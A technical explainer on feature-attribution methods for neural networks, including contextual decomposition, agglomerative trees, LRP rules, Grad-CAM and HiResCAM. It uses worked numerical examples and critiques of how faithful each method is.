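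Jin and colleagues address this by averaging over contexts. They use a language model to sample 20 alternatives for the ten words around the phrase, and replace the effect of β in the actual sentence with its average effect across these samples. On SST phrases, this raised the correlation with human labels from 0.47 to 0.57 for the LSTM, though running the phrase alone had already reached 0.56. The gain was larger for the transformer BERT, from 0.31 to 0.60. But the average describes what a phrase usually does, so, as they accept, it is closer to an explanation of the model's general behaviour. An attribution for one prediction can reasonably depend on the actual context, as long as nobody reads β as the phrase's effect in isolation.

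Jumelet and colleagues worry about the opposite, that β leaves out too much. Suppose the forget gate is 0.9 at every step, with 0.6 coming from its bias and 0.3 from words outside the phrase. After ten steps, 35% of the phrase's original contribution is still in the memory. But β keeps only the share that the bias lets through, 0.6% of the original contribution, and the rest of the 35% has moved to γ. In a sentence with a long gap between subject and verb, the words in between help control when the subject's information comes out, so the original rule attributes little of that information to the subject.

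They therefore assign to β the products in which the phrase supplies the signal and other words supply the gate, following the same reasoning as LRP-all. This restores the full 35%. In the table above, it moves 0.10 from γ to β. Products in which the phrase supplies only the gate stay in γ.

### Recurrent networks after the LSTM

Contextual decomposition has versions for convolutional networks, which the next section covers, and for transformers. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses the method mainly to find the attention heads that carry out a task. *DePass* (2025) instead splits a transformer's activations into one part for every input token.

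Many newer recurrent networks are selective state-space models, such as Mamba. Their central update is simpler than an LSTM's:

h_t = a_t · h_{t−1} + b_t · u_t

Here u_t is the signal at position t, and the network computes the coefficients a_t and b_t from the input. No tanh or sigmoid surrounds the sum. If we hold the coefficients at their values for one particular input, the final state is

h_T = Σ (a_{t+1} · … · a_T) · b_t · u_t

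with one term for each position. Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *READ*, use this sum to attribute video classifications to patches of individual frames. One forward pass gives the contributions of all positions, so there is no need for a separate pass for each.

If the coefficients are held fixed, a frame gets no credit for its effect on them, which is the same drawback LRP-all has. *MambaLIFT* (2026) lists this as a gap in existing methods for image models of this kind, because those methods don't directly divide the change in the target score between the selection of coefficients and the passage of information through the state.

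The exact sum also covers only part of the network. Trędowicz and colleagues have to approximate how each block's output affects the final score, and they correct for a convolution that mixes neighbouring patches before the update. In Mamba language models, a non-linear function called SiLU follows that convolution. *LaTIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) applies SiLU to each token's part separately, but the results don't add up exactly to SiLU of the whole. For two parts of 1 each, they total 1.46, while SiLU(2) is 1.76. Taking SiLU out of the network removes the error, but the network then has to be retrained.

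## Contextual decomposition in convolutional networks

In a convolutional network, contextual decomposition needs rules for convolutions, ReLUs and max-pooling, but not for products, because the network has no gates. Two groups developed these rules independently. Godin, Demuynck and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Character-Aware Neural Networks for Word-Level Prediction*, wrote rules for small networks that read a word letter by letter. Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions*, began with similar rules, found that they worked poorly on large image networks and changed two of them.

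As in an LSTM, every activation splits into β, the part that comes from a chosen group of inputs, and γ, the rest. The two sets of rules can give quite different values of β, even in a small network. One example has inputs (1, 2, −1) and a filter with weights (1, 1) and a bias of −1, followed by a ReLU and max-pooling. The filter has two positions, or windows, and the group contains only the second input.

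| | Window 1: inputs 1 and 2 | Window 2: inputs 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| From input 2 | 2 | 2 |
| From the other input | 1 | −1 |
| Bias | −1 | −1 |
| Sum | 2 | 0 |
| After the ReLU | 2 | 0 |

Max-pooling keeps the larger value, so the output is 2.

### Averaging the ReLU over orders

A convolution is a weighted sum, so it is easy to split. Godin and colleagues assign the terms from inputs in the group to β and the terms from all other inputs to γ, and keep the bias separate for now. In window 1, the β terms sum to 2, the γ terms sum to 1, and the bias is −1.

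They average over orders for the ReLU, as Murdoch and colleagues did for the tanh. The table shows the credit input 2 gets in each of the six orders.

| Order | Output before input 2 joins | Output after | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 2, input 1, bias | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Input 2, bias, input 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Input 1, input 2, bias | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Input 1, bias, input 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Bias, input 2, input 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
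| Bias, input 1, input 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The average is 11/6. By the same calculation, input 1 contributes 5/6 and the bias −4/6. Godin and colleagues put both into γ, which is therefore 1/6.

At the max-pooling step, the method finds the window with the highest total and passes on that window's β and γ. Taking the largest β and the largest γ separately could combine numbers from different windows, which would not generally add up to the output. Here window 1 has the highest total, so β = 11/6 and γ = 1/6. In a full network, a linear layer then gives the group score, as in an LSTM.

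The max-pooling rule gives no credit to inputs outside the winning window, so its attributions can be arbitrary when two windows tie. With the inputs (1, 2, 1), both windows output 2. If the software keeps the first window, the first input receives 5/6 and the third receives nothing, although both have the same role in the network.

Godin and colleagues point out that β and γ add up exactly to the activation, but that the division between them is an approximation. Murdoch and colleagues preferred to put the bias first in every order, which leaves only the last two rows of the table and would make β 3/2. Both results satisfy β + γ = 2, so we can't use the sum to decide which is right.

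Godin and colleagues used these rules to study how networks infer grammatical features from spelling in Finnish, Spanish and Swedish. In Spanish, the ending -a often marks a feminine word, but "gusta" ("likes") is a verb, so it has no gender. In the group scores, the ending was evidence for "feminine" and the stem "gust" was evidence against it.

Godin and colleagues then looked at all the test words that end in -a but are not feminine. The network wrongly labelled 44 of them feminine and avoided this mistake on the other 199. The two sets did not differ significantly in their strongest positive evidence (p = 1.000), and the difference in their strongest negative evidence had a p-value of 0.070. Godin and colleagues conclude that the network avoids the mistake when the negative evidence outweighs the ending. This is plausible, but a p-value of 0.070 supports it only weakly.

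### Sharing out the bias

Singh and colleagues divide the bias between the group and the rest before the ReLU, in proportion to the size of their contributions. If W stands for the weights of a convolutional or fully connected layer and b for its bias, then

β_new = Wβ + b · |Wβ| / (|Wβ| + |Wγ|)

γ_new = Wγ + b · |Wγ| / (|Wβ| + |Wγ|)

They apply this separately to every activation in the layer. At a ReLU, they no longer average over orders:

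β_new = ReLU(β)

γ_new = ReLU(β + γ) − ReLU(β)

Max-pooling works as before. In window 1 of the example, input 2 contributes 2 and input 1 contributes 1, so two thirds of the bias goes to input 2. Its β is 2 − 2/3 = 4/3, which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and γ is 2/3.

Occlusion gives input 2 a score of 2, because setting it to zero reduces the output from 2 to 0. Build-up gives it a score of 1, because starting from all zeros and restoring only input 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. In this example, the methods differ only in how much of the bias they attribute to input 2.

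| Method | Score of input 2 | Share of the bias charged to input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 2 | none |
| Godin and colleagues | 11/6 | 1/6 |
| Average with the bias first | 3/2 | 1/2 |
| Singh and colleagues | 4/3 | 2/3 |
| Build-up | 1 | all |

With occlusion, input 1 is still present and its contribution of 1 exactly offsets the bias, so input 2 adds its full 2. With build-up, input 2 has to offset the bias by itself. Under Godin and colleagues' rules, this happens in only one of the six orders, when the bias comes first and input 2 second. If the bias always comes first, that order is one of only two, and the average is 3/2. This is also the Shapley value of input 2 in this network with zeros as the replacement. Singh and colleagues' 4/3 comes from a proportional formula rather than from any comparison of outputs with and without input 2.

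That formula also makes β depend on the context, which Jin and colleagues criticise in both it and the averaging formula. If input 1 were 2 instead of 1, the bias would split evenly and the score of input 2 would rise from 4/3 to 3/2, although input 2 and the filter had not changed. The build-up score of input 2 would remain 1.

### Why the first rules failed on ImageNet

Singh and colleagues judged from heatmaps that averaging over orders "did not perform well" on deeper networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Dividing the bias made the maps less noisy, and changing the ReLU rule stopped scores from becoming unrealistically large in regions that should not affect the prediction. The two changes made little difference on their smaller networks for film reviews and handwritten digits.

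The reason may be that a negative bias often acts as a threshold, keeping a neuron's output at zero when the evidence is weak. If a group contributes 0.5 to a neuron with a bias of −1 and nothing else contributes, the neuron outputs 0. But the group comes before the bias in half of the orders and gets credit for 0.5 in those, so averaging over the orders gives a β of 0.25 and a γ of −0.25. Weak signals from an empty background can leak into the next layer in this way. If the bias is divided first, the group receives all of it, and the ReLU sets the resulting β of −0.5 to zero.

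Averaging also allows β to be negative after a ReLU, and negative weights in the next layer can turn it into large positive credit. Suppose each of a hundred neurons without biases receives −5 from the group and 6 from everything else. Each outputs 1, which the average splits into a β of −2.5 and a γ of 3.5. If a neuron in the next layer has a weight of −1 from all hundred, its β is 250 and its γ is −350. The sum is −100, so this neuron outputs 0, but the average gives it a β of 125 after the ReLU. Without the group, the sum would have been −600 and the neuron would still have output 0, so the group receives 125 units of credit despite having no effect on the neuron's output.

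With Singh and colleagues' ReLU rule, the group's β is already zero after the first hundred neurons. VGG-16, the image network they explained, has 13 convolutional layers, so such errors can accumulate from layer to layer. Godin and colleagues' network had only one convolutional layer, followed directly by max-pooling and a linear layer, which may explain why the problem did not affect them.

The new rule, however, can leave inhibition out of a group's score. In the example, the group lowers each of the hundred neurons from 6 to 1, but its β is zero. The rule also still gives credit to some neurons whose output is 0. In window 2 of the small convolution, the output is 0, but β is 4/3 and γ is −4/3, because the group alone would have activated the neuron.

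Singh and colleagues' rules are close to build-up. If a network has no biases and no max-pooling, β goes through the same calculations as an image in which everything outside the group is zero, so the group score equals the build-up score with a reference input of zeros. In ordinary networks, the two scores differ because of how the biases are divided and the max-pooling winners are selected. Singh and colleagues compared the two methods on VGG-16 and found that the activations look similar in the early layers and diverge in later ones.

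Contextual decomposition never runs the network on an altered image, but it may still share a common problem with methods that remove inputs, which is their reliance on out-of-distribution images. If β nearly reproduces the activations of an isolated patch on an empty background, it describes how the network handles that unusual input. The method also has a reference input, although the user never chooses one, because β starts as a copy of the image with zeros outside the group.

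### Zero divided by zero

The formula for dividing the bias fails when the group's contribution β and the rest's contribution γ are both zero. This happens in the network f(x1, x2) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) at (1, 1). If the group is x1, each input contributes −1 to the hidden neuron, so the formula divides that neuron's bias of 1 equally, and β and γ are both −½. After the ReLU, β is 0 and γ is ReLU(−1) − 0 = 0. Dividing the output neuron's bias of 1 in proportion to these contributions then gives 0/0.

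A program needs a convention for this case. Dividing the bias equally would give x1 and x2 ½ each, the same as Integrated Gradients. This agreement would be a coincidence, because a third input with no effect on the score would also receive ½, as would x1 and x2 taken together as one group. Giving the bias to neither part would make β + γ equal 0 when the score is 1. Godin and colleagues' rules avoid the division by zero and give each input 1/6, as in the calculation over all six orders in the LSTM section.

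The formula works well before saturation. At (¼, ¼), each input receives ¼, and the two add up to the score of ½. An exact 0/0 should be uncommon in a large network, where most neurons have many inputs. But when the contributions are close to zero, small changes in them can greatly change how the bias is split. If a group contributes 0.001 to a neuron and the rest contributes nothing, the group receives the whole bias, however large it is, but if the rest contributes 0.009, the group receives only a tenth of it.

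### Growing groups

A group score is useful only if one knows which groups to examine, and a photograph contains far too many to try them all. Singh and colleagues' solution is agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), which starts from single inputs and builds larger groups out of them:

1. Compute the group score of every single word or pixel and rank them.
2. Add those at the top of the ranking to a tree. A cut-off setting determines how many.
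3. Extend each selected group by one neighbour in every possible way. In a text the neighbour is the next word on either side, and in an image it is an adjacent pixel.
4. Rank each extended group by its score minus the score of the group before the extension.
5. Repeat from step 2. For text, stop when the tree includes every word. For images, stop after a fixed number of rounds and merge the remaining groups one at a time.

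The user sees the tree with a score for each group. In "not very good", "very" and "good" first combine into a strongly positive phrase, and adding "not" makes the whole phrase negative. Each score takes about as much computation as one forward pass, so for VGG-16 Singh and colleagues started from 14-by-14 superpixels instead of single pixels.

They call the difference in step 4 an interaction score, which is slightly misleading because it includes what the new input would contribute on its own. In an additive function such as x1 + x2, the inputs don't interact, but adding x2 to a group containing x1 still gives a score of x2. Isolating the interaction would also require subtracting the new input's own score, as Murdoch and colleagues did for negations.

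Even that subtraction can miss an interaction when the bias is already divided between the inputs. In the small convolution, Singh and colleagues' rules give 4/3 to input 2, 2/3 to input 1 and 2 to the pair, so the apparent interaction is zero. Build-up gives 1 to input 2 alone, 0 to input 1 alone and 2 to the pair. The extra 1 arises because the negative bias is applied only once when the inputs appear together.

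Singh and colleagues use the trees to look for faults. In one example, an LSTM classified a negative film review as positive. The tree correctly scored "a great ensemble cast" as positive and a longer phrase about failing to lift the film "out of the ordinary" as negative. The score became positive only when the two phrases joined, so the mistake seems to lie in how the LSTM combined them. In a photograph of an ice hockey player, the tree for the class "puck" contained one patch on the puck and another on the skates. The score for "puck" stood out from those of the other leading classes only after these patches had merged. Singh and colleagues infer that the network had learned to treat skates as evidence for pucks. Covering the skates and running the network again would test this explanation directly.

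### Eleven students

To test whether the trees help people, Singh and colleagues recruited eleven graduate students at their own institution who had taken a class in machine learning. The students saw explanations of two networks' predictions and had to pick the more accurate network. One network was the original, and the other was a copy with some of its weights randomly shuffled.

| Data | Weights shuffled | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
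|---|---|---|---|
| SST film reviews | 25% | 85.8% | 79.8% |
| MNIST handwritten digits | 25% | 97.7% | 79.6% |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.8% | 42.8% | 32.3% |

Each question showed two examples, one that only the first network classified correctly and one that only the second did, so the students could not simply choose the network that got the example right. They saw explanations from ACD, contextual decomposition without the tree, Integrated Gradients and occlusion, and answered three questions for each method on each dataset.

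On SST, only ACD and plain contextual decomposition did better than guessing. ACD's lead over Integrated Gradients and occlusion was statistically significant, but its lead over plain contextual decomposition was not, so the SST results don't show that the tree helped beyond the group scores. On MNIST, all the methods did about equally well. On ImageNet, only ACD did better than guessing, but its leads over the other methods had p-values between 0.07 and 0.15, which Singh and colleagues describe as "only statistically suggestive".

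Eleven students each answered three questions, giving only 33 answers for each method and dataset. If the answers were independent, guessing would often get anywhere from about a third to two thirds of them correct. All the students also saw the same three sets of examples, so the results may depend on which examples were used.

In a second task, the students ranked the four explanations of a correct prediction by how much each made them trust the network. ACD ranked significantly higher than every other method on SST and ImageNet (p < 0.005), with an average rank of 3.5 on ImageNet, where 4 was the best possible. On MNIST, it ranked significantly higher than occlusion but not the other methods.

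Choosing the better network tests whether an explanation is useful, and ranking explanations by trust is closer to testing whether they are plausible. Neither task measures faithfulness. A method that highlighted sensible phrases regardless of what the network did would probably rank high for trust.

### Stability under attack

Singh and colleagues also tested the trees on adversarial images, which are altered slightly so that the network predicts the wrong class. They ranked the pixels of an MNIST digit by when each pixel joined the tree, and did the same for the altered digit. They computed the correlation between the two rankings, averaging the results for the original class and the wrong one. For comparison, they grew trees in the same way but scored the groups by occlusion. Each row of the table averages over 100 predictions.

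| Attack | ACD | Trees grown with occlusion |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| DeepFool | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Boundary | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| Gradient | 0.66 | 0.20 |
| FGSM | 0.59 | 0.13 |

ACD was far more stable against every attack. Singh and colleagues take this as evidence that its trees capture fundamental features of the image and ignore noise. That would be an advantage in an explanation of the image, but an attribution should explain the network, and the attack has changed the network's prediction. Some part of the network's computation must have changed too, and a faithful method might be expected to show this. A method that ignored the network and always added pixels from the centre outwards would achieve a correlation of 1.

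The low correlations for occlusion don't prove that it is less faithful either. Covering a single pixel of a digit usually changes the score very little, so tiny differences may decide the pixels' ranking. A more informative test would check whether the pixels that joined a tree early affected the network more than those that joined late.

### Beyond convolutional networks

Jin and colleagues compared the original rules with Singh and colleagues' version on LSTMs and the transformer BERT. They say that, for LSTMs, the new version applies the activation function to β alone, as in ReLU(β), instead of averaging over orders. They also tested their own method, Sampling and Occlusion, which removes a phrase and averages the resulting fall in the score over many choices of neighbouring words. The table extends the earlier table of correlations with linear models and human labels.

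| Test | LSTM, original rules | LSTM, Singh and colleagues | BERT, original rules | BERT, Singh and colleagues | BERT, Sampling and Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST words | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| SST phrases | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| Yelp words | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Relation extraction words | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The new rules did better than the original ones on BERT in all four tests and worse on the LSTMs. One difficulty is that a ReLU is zero at zero but a sigmoid is ½, so if β is the sigmoid of the group's contribution, a group that contributes nothing to a gate still receives ½. Sampling and Occlusion did much better on BERT than either set of rules, although it needs no rules for individual layers. Like the earlier correlations, these results are weak evidence of faithfulness.

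ACD's procedure for growing groups works with any method that scores groups, not only contextual decomposition. Jin and colleagues combined it with their context-averaged version of contextual decomposition to explain an LSTM that identifies relations between people. They extracted "a sister" followed by a person's name as a pattern for siblings, which they did not find in the same example using the original scores.

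For transformers, Hsu and colleagues use Singh and colleagues' formula in the linear layers and add rules for attention. An attention head computes its weights by comparing a query from one position with a key from every visible position and applying a softmax. It then averages the value vectors, which carry the information, using these weights. At each step, including the softmax, Hsu and colleagues calculate β from the β parts alone and assign the remainder to γ.

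Splitting the softmax can give the group too little credit when a position outside the group attends to one inside it. Suppose that ten words are visible and a word outside the group gives 90% of its attention to the group's only word. In the first layer, its query contains nothing from the group, so the β parts of all ten comparisons are zero, and the softmax gives each word a weight of 0.1. The group is therefore credited with one tenth of its value vector instead of nine tenths, and the other eight tenths go to γ. Jin and colleagues avoid splitting the softmax in their own method for BERT. If the actual attention weights are not split, β can keep the full nine tenths, by the same reasoning as in LRP-all.

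Hsu and colleagues also encountered numerical instability after many layers, especially where β and γ had opposite signs. In such cases they set one of the two to zero and the other to their sum, so a β of 125 and a γ of −225 would become 0 and −100. This keeps the numbers manageable and preserves the total, but it changes the division between the group and everything else, which the method is supposed to measure. They describe their equations as involving "no approximations". That is true of the sum β + γ, but β's share of it still depends on conventions.

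To find the attention heads behind a task, the method sets β to the difference between a head's output and its average output on other texts, and follows β forwards through the network. One task is to complete "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Across three tasks, the method scored 97% on average at recovering the heads that researchers had previously identified by hand, where chance would score 50%. It took seconds, while an older method often took hours. For the same number of heads, however, the sets researchers had chosen by hand reproduced the model's behaviour better. These tests give some support for using the rules to find important heads, but they don't test the scores of individual words.

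Singh, Murdoch and Yu list two further extensions on their code page. One of them, TRIM, assigns scores to transformed versions of the input, such as the frequencies that make up an image. This can work by treating the step that turns frequencies back into pixels as an extra first layer. A group can then consist of fine detail across the whole image, which no patch of pixels could isolate.

The other extension, CDEP, aims to make networks generalise better by penalising contextual decomposition scores during training. If a network relies on a feature it should ignore, such as the cross on the X-rays in the earlier example, the penalty can push that feature's β towards zero. But the network may still use the feature if β is not faithful. With the ReLU rule above, a group can strongly inhibit a neuron and still have a β of zero, so a low score after training is not enough to show that the network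 has stopped relying on that group.

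## Heatmaps for image networks

All the methods described so far can produce a heatmap for a photograph, but its appearance depends partly on the structure of convolutional networks. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) explains that backpropagation reuses a convolution's shared weights in flipped order. A pixel's slope therefore sums contributions from every window that contains the pixel.

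A neuron's receptive field, the region of the image that can influence it, grows with depth. In VGG-16, a neuron in the first layer depends on 3 by 3 pixels, while a neuron in the last convolutional layer depends on 196 by 196 pixels, most of a 224 by 224 photograph. Over the same layers, pooling shrinks the feature maps from 224 by 224 positions to 14 by 14. The deep layers therefore respond to whole objects but record their positions only roughly.

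### Why the maps are grainy

Max-pooling is one cause, because it passes the gradient only to the largest value in each window. If a window contains 5, 4.9, 1 and 0, the neuron with 5 receives the whole gradient and the others receive none, even the one with 4.9. Average pooling would give each neuron a quarter of it.

A convolution that moves two pixels at a time (a stride of 2) also leaves a pattern. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) uses a 16-by-16 image in which every pixel is 1, a filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1, and the sum of all the outputs as the score. The windows don't overlap, so the filter multiplies each pixel by only one of the four weights. One pixel in four has a slope of −1 and the others have a slope of 1, although all the pixels are identical.

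This pattern is correct here, although it is usually called noise. The score is a linear function of the pixels, and gradient × input gives 192 − 64 = 128, exactly the score. But these slopes describe single pixels, while people looking at a heatmap want to know about objects and their parts.

In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measured the grain in gradient maps by splitting the maps into coarse and fine patterns. In a ResNet50, each max-pooling step strengthened the fine patterns, even before training. Average pooling strengthened them much less. Removing the fine patterns barely affected how well the gradient predicted small changes in the score. Muzellec and colleagues therefore filter them out, which improved the results of every gradient-based method they tried on tests that delete and restore pixels. However, they chose the filter strength that maximised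 results on such tests with training images, so the improvement is partly due to tuning.

### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

Two older methods produce cleaner maps by changing how signals pass back through a ReLU. Deconvolution, which Zeiler and Fergus introduced, is otherwise the same as backpropagation. Guided backpropagation combines its rule with the ordinary one. Suppose a slope of 3 or −3 arrives from the layer above:

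| Input to the ReLU | Slope from above | Gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary gradient passes if the ReLU was active, deconvolution passes only positive slopes, and guided backpropagation requires both conditions.

Deconvolution and guided backpropagation discard negative slopes, which causes an error in the two-input network f(x1, x2) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2). Increasing either input raises the score by lowering the activation of a neuron with a negative output weight, so the slope passed back to the ReLU is −1. At (¼, ¼), before saturation, the gradient is 1 for each input, but both methods give 0.

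A more serious problem is that the clean maps can be approximate copies of the input image, whatever the class. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved this for guided backpropagation in a network with one convolutional layer and random weights, in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. At each patch, the method adds up the filters that responded positively, each with a positive weight. These filters resemble the patch on average, so their sum does too. The class affects only the sizes of the weights, and these differences average out over many filters. Deconvolution gives random noise in the same network, but it also reconstructs the image if max-pooling is added, because the responses that max-pooling keeps come mostly from filters that matched their patch.

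In a trained VGG-16 the reconstruction is partial, since the early layers filter out patches without edges. Nie and colleagues compared the maps for two randomly chosen classes on 10,000 photographs. Gradient maps differed far more between classes than the maps from the other two methods. They also altered a picture of a panda slightly so that the network labelled it "busby", which changed the gradient map a great deal but hardly changed the other two. Guided backpropagation also gave nearly the same map when the fully connected layers had random weights (a later section covers this kind of check). Its sharp outlines are therefore poor evidence of what led to a particular prediction.

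### LRP with different rules at different depths

Users of LRP often combine several rules because the ε-rule alone produces heatmaps as grainy as those from gradient × input, and the z⁺-rule alone leaves out evidence against the class.

The αβ-rule, which Samek and colleagues describe, treats the positive and negative parts of a neuron's sum separately:

R_j = Σ_k [ α · (a_j w_jk)⁺ / Σ (a_j w_jk)⁺ − β · (a_j w_jk)⁻ / Σ (a_j w_jk)⁻ ] · R_k

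The superscripts mark the positive and negative parts, and α − β = 1. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z⁺-rule. The γ-rule multiplies the positive weights and any positive bias by 1 + γ, then divides the relevance as the ε-rule does. The table applies these rules to neuron A from the earlier LRP example, which has a relevance of 8, parts of 4 and −1, and a bias of 1.

| Rule | Part of 4 | Part of −1 | Bias |
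|---|---|---|---|
| ε-rule, ε = 0 | 8 | −2 | 2 |
| γ-rule, γ = 1 | 7.1 | −0.9 | 1.8 |
| αβ-rule, α = 2, β = 1 | 16 | −8 | 0 |
| αβ-rule, α = 1, β = 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

A common arrangement uses the ε-rule near the output, the γ-rule or αβ-rule in the earlier convolutional layers, and a special pixel rule at the input. Negative contributions near the output help distinguish one class from another, so they are worth keeping. In the early layers, many positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, which makes the heatmap grainy. Favouring the positive ones makes it smoother.

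Pixels need their own rule because they are not activations. An activation of 0 means that a pattern is absent, but a pixel value of 0 means black. The pixel rule replaces the part x_i w_ij with

x_i w_ij − l · w_ij⁺ − h · w_ij⁻

where l and h are the lowest and highest values that a pixel can have. If these are 0 and 1 and the weight is −2, a black pixel has a part of 2 and a white pixel has a part of 0. The rule can therefore credit a black pixel for being dark, which Integrated Gradients with a black reference input cannot do.

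These reasons are sensible, but they don't prove that the resulting division is faithful. Samek and colleagues recommend α = 2 and β = 1 partly because the heatmaps are "nice-looking", which concerns their plausibility.

### Class activation mapping

Another way to avoid the grain is to stop before reaching the pixels. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced class activation mapping (CAM) for networks with a simple ending. The last convolutional layer produces maps A_1, A_2 and so on, the network adds up each map over all positions p, and the class score is a weighted sum of these totals:

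S = Σ_k w_k · Σ_p A_k(p)

Exchanging the two sums gives

S = Σ_p M(p), with M(p) = Σ_k w_k A_k(p)

M is the class activation map. It satisfies completeness, because its values add up to the class score (Zhou and colleagues set the final bias to zero). If the network averages each feature map instead of summing it, every value in M is divided by the number of positions. Enlarging M to the size of the photograph gives the heatmap.

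Most networks of the time ended in several fully connected layers, so Zhou and colleagues had to replace these layers and retrain. This usually lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points. AlexNet's error rose further, from 42.6% to 51.1%. Adding two convolutional layers brought it down to 44.9%.

### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need for retraining. Their method has four steps:

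1. Compute the slope of the target score with respect to every value in the chosen convolutional layer's maps.
2. Average the slopes over each map to get that map's weight w_k.
3. Add up the maps with these weights and apply a ReLU to the result.
4. Enlarge the result to the size of the photograph by interpolation.

In a network where CAM applies, the slope is the same at every position of a map, so averaging the slopes discards no information and the weighted sum equals the CAM map up to a constant factor.

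As an example, take two maps of 2 by 2 positions, with weights 0.5 and −1 (semicolons separate the rows):

0.5 · [1 0; 0 2] − 1 · [0 3; 0 1] = [0.5 −3; 0 0]

The ReLU removes the strong evidence against the class at the top right, leaving the heatmap [0.5 0; 0 0]. At the bottom right, evidence of 1 for the class and 1 against it cancels, so that position looks the same as the bottom left, which has no evidence either way. If the network simply added up the weighted maps, the score would be −2.5, but the heatmap would show only support for the class. Software usually rescales the largest value to 1, which makes even weak support look strong.

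Selvaraju and colleagues apply the ReLU to show only the regions that support the class, and because the maps located objects less well without it. To see the evidence against a class, they reverse the signs of the slopes before averaging, which gives [0 3; 0 0] here. Neither map gives contributions that add up to the score.

The maps can still reveal faults in a network. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses and found with Grad-CAM that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added images of male nurses and female doctors, test accuracy rose from 82% to 90%.

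### Highlighting what the network cannot see

Averaging the slopes can make Grad-CAM highlight the wrong position. The weight of 0.5 for the map [1 0; 0 2] could come from slopes of ½ at all four positions or from the slopes [2 0; 0 0]. In the second case, the network uses only the top left, but Grad-CAM still multiplies the whole map by 0.5 and gets [0.5 0; 0 1], which is brightest at the bottom right, a position that has no effect.

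*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) multiplies each value by its own slope instead, which gives [2 0; 0 0]. This is gradient × input applied to the last convolutional layer. If only one fully connected layer follows, the score is a linear function of the convolutional layer's values, so HiResCAM gives each value's exact contribution, apart from the bias. If more layers follow, the saturation problems described earlier return.

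Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested this on a network similar to VGG-16. They fixed some weights at zero so that the bottom 54 rows of the image, 24% of its area, could not affect the output. The correct class was among the network's top five predictions for 87.0% of photographs, compared with 90.4% for an unrestricted version. They then ran the network on 100 composite images, each with one animal in the bottom 54 rows and another of the same species above them.

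They measured a heatmap's size as the square root of the sum of its squared values, then divided the size in the invisible rows by the total size. Grad-CAM scored 22.7% on average, while a perfectly uniform heatmap would score 49%. Of the eight CAM methods they tried, only HiResCAM scored zero. These results are strong evidence against averaging the slopes, because the network's construction guarantees that the invisible rows have no effect.

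### The objection to enlarging

HiResCAM failed in a different way in the same experiment. Its enlarged map was blank over 61% of the image, although only 24% of the image could not affect the network's output. The fixed weights removed the lower 9 of the 14 rows in the last convolutional map, but the remaining rows have large receptive fields that reach well into the part of the photograph the heatmap leaves blank.

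Enlarging a coarse map assumes that each position represents the patch of pixels directly beneath it. In an ordinary VGG-16, that patch is 16 by 16 pixels, but the receptive field is 196 by 196. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) therefore spreads each value over a region with bell-shaped weights, since pixels near the centre of a receptive field usually have the most influence. This is more realistic than ordinary interpolation, but it doesn't show which pixels in the region mattered for a given photograph.

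Other researchers try to recover the lost detail. Belharbi, Sarraf and colleagues (2021) note in *F-CAM* that some networks shrink the image by a factor of 32, and they train a decoder to produce full-size maps. *FeatUp* (2024) enlarges the network's features before computing the map. Both methods can locate small objects more precisely, but a sharp edge in the map may come from the enlarging step rather than the classifier.

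### Resolution or class

Choosing a layer involves a trade-off between detail and sensitivity to the class. A map for the last convolutional layer usually differs clearly between "cat" and "dog" but has only 14 by 14 values. Guided backpropagation shows details as fine as whiskers but gives almost the same map for both classes. The plain gradient is detailed and changes with the class but is often too grainy to read.

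Selvaraju and colleagues tried to combine both advantages in Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the enlarged Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map. They showed online workers a map and asked which of two objects in the photograph it showed. The workers were right 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% with guided backpropagation alone. If the two objects were the only choices, guessing would have been right half the time.

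For a photograph labelled "tiger cat", the combined map highlights the stripes, which Selvaraju and colleagues treat as important features for that prediction. Work by Nie and colleagues gives reason to doubt this interpretation. Grad-CAM selects the region, but guided backpropagation supplies the detail within it and would probably have shown the stripes even if the network had recognised the cat by its ears. Covering the stripes and running the network again would be a better test of whether the prediction depends on them.

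### Networks that supply their own contributions

Instead of looking for a better method, one can build a network that is easier to divide. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, replace each neuron's weighted sum with

B-cos(x; w) = ŵ·x · |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

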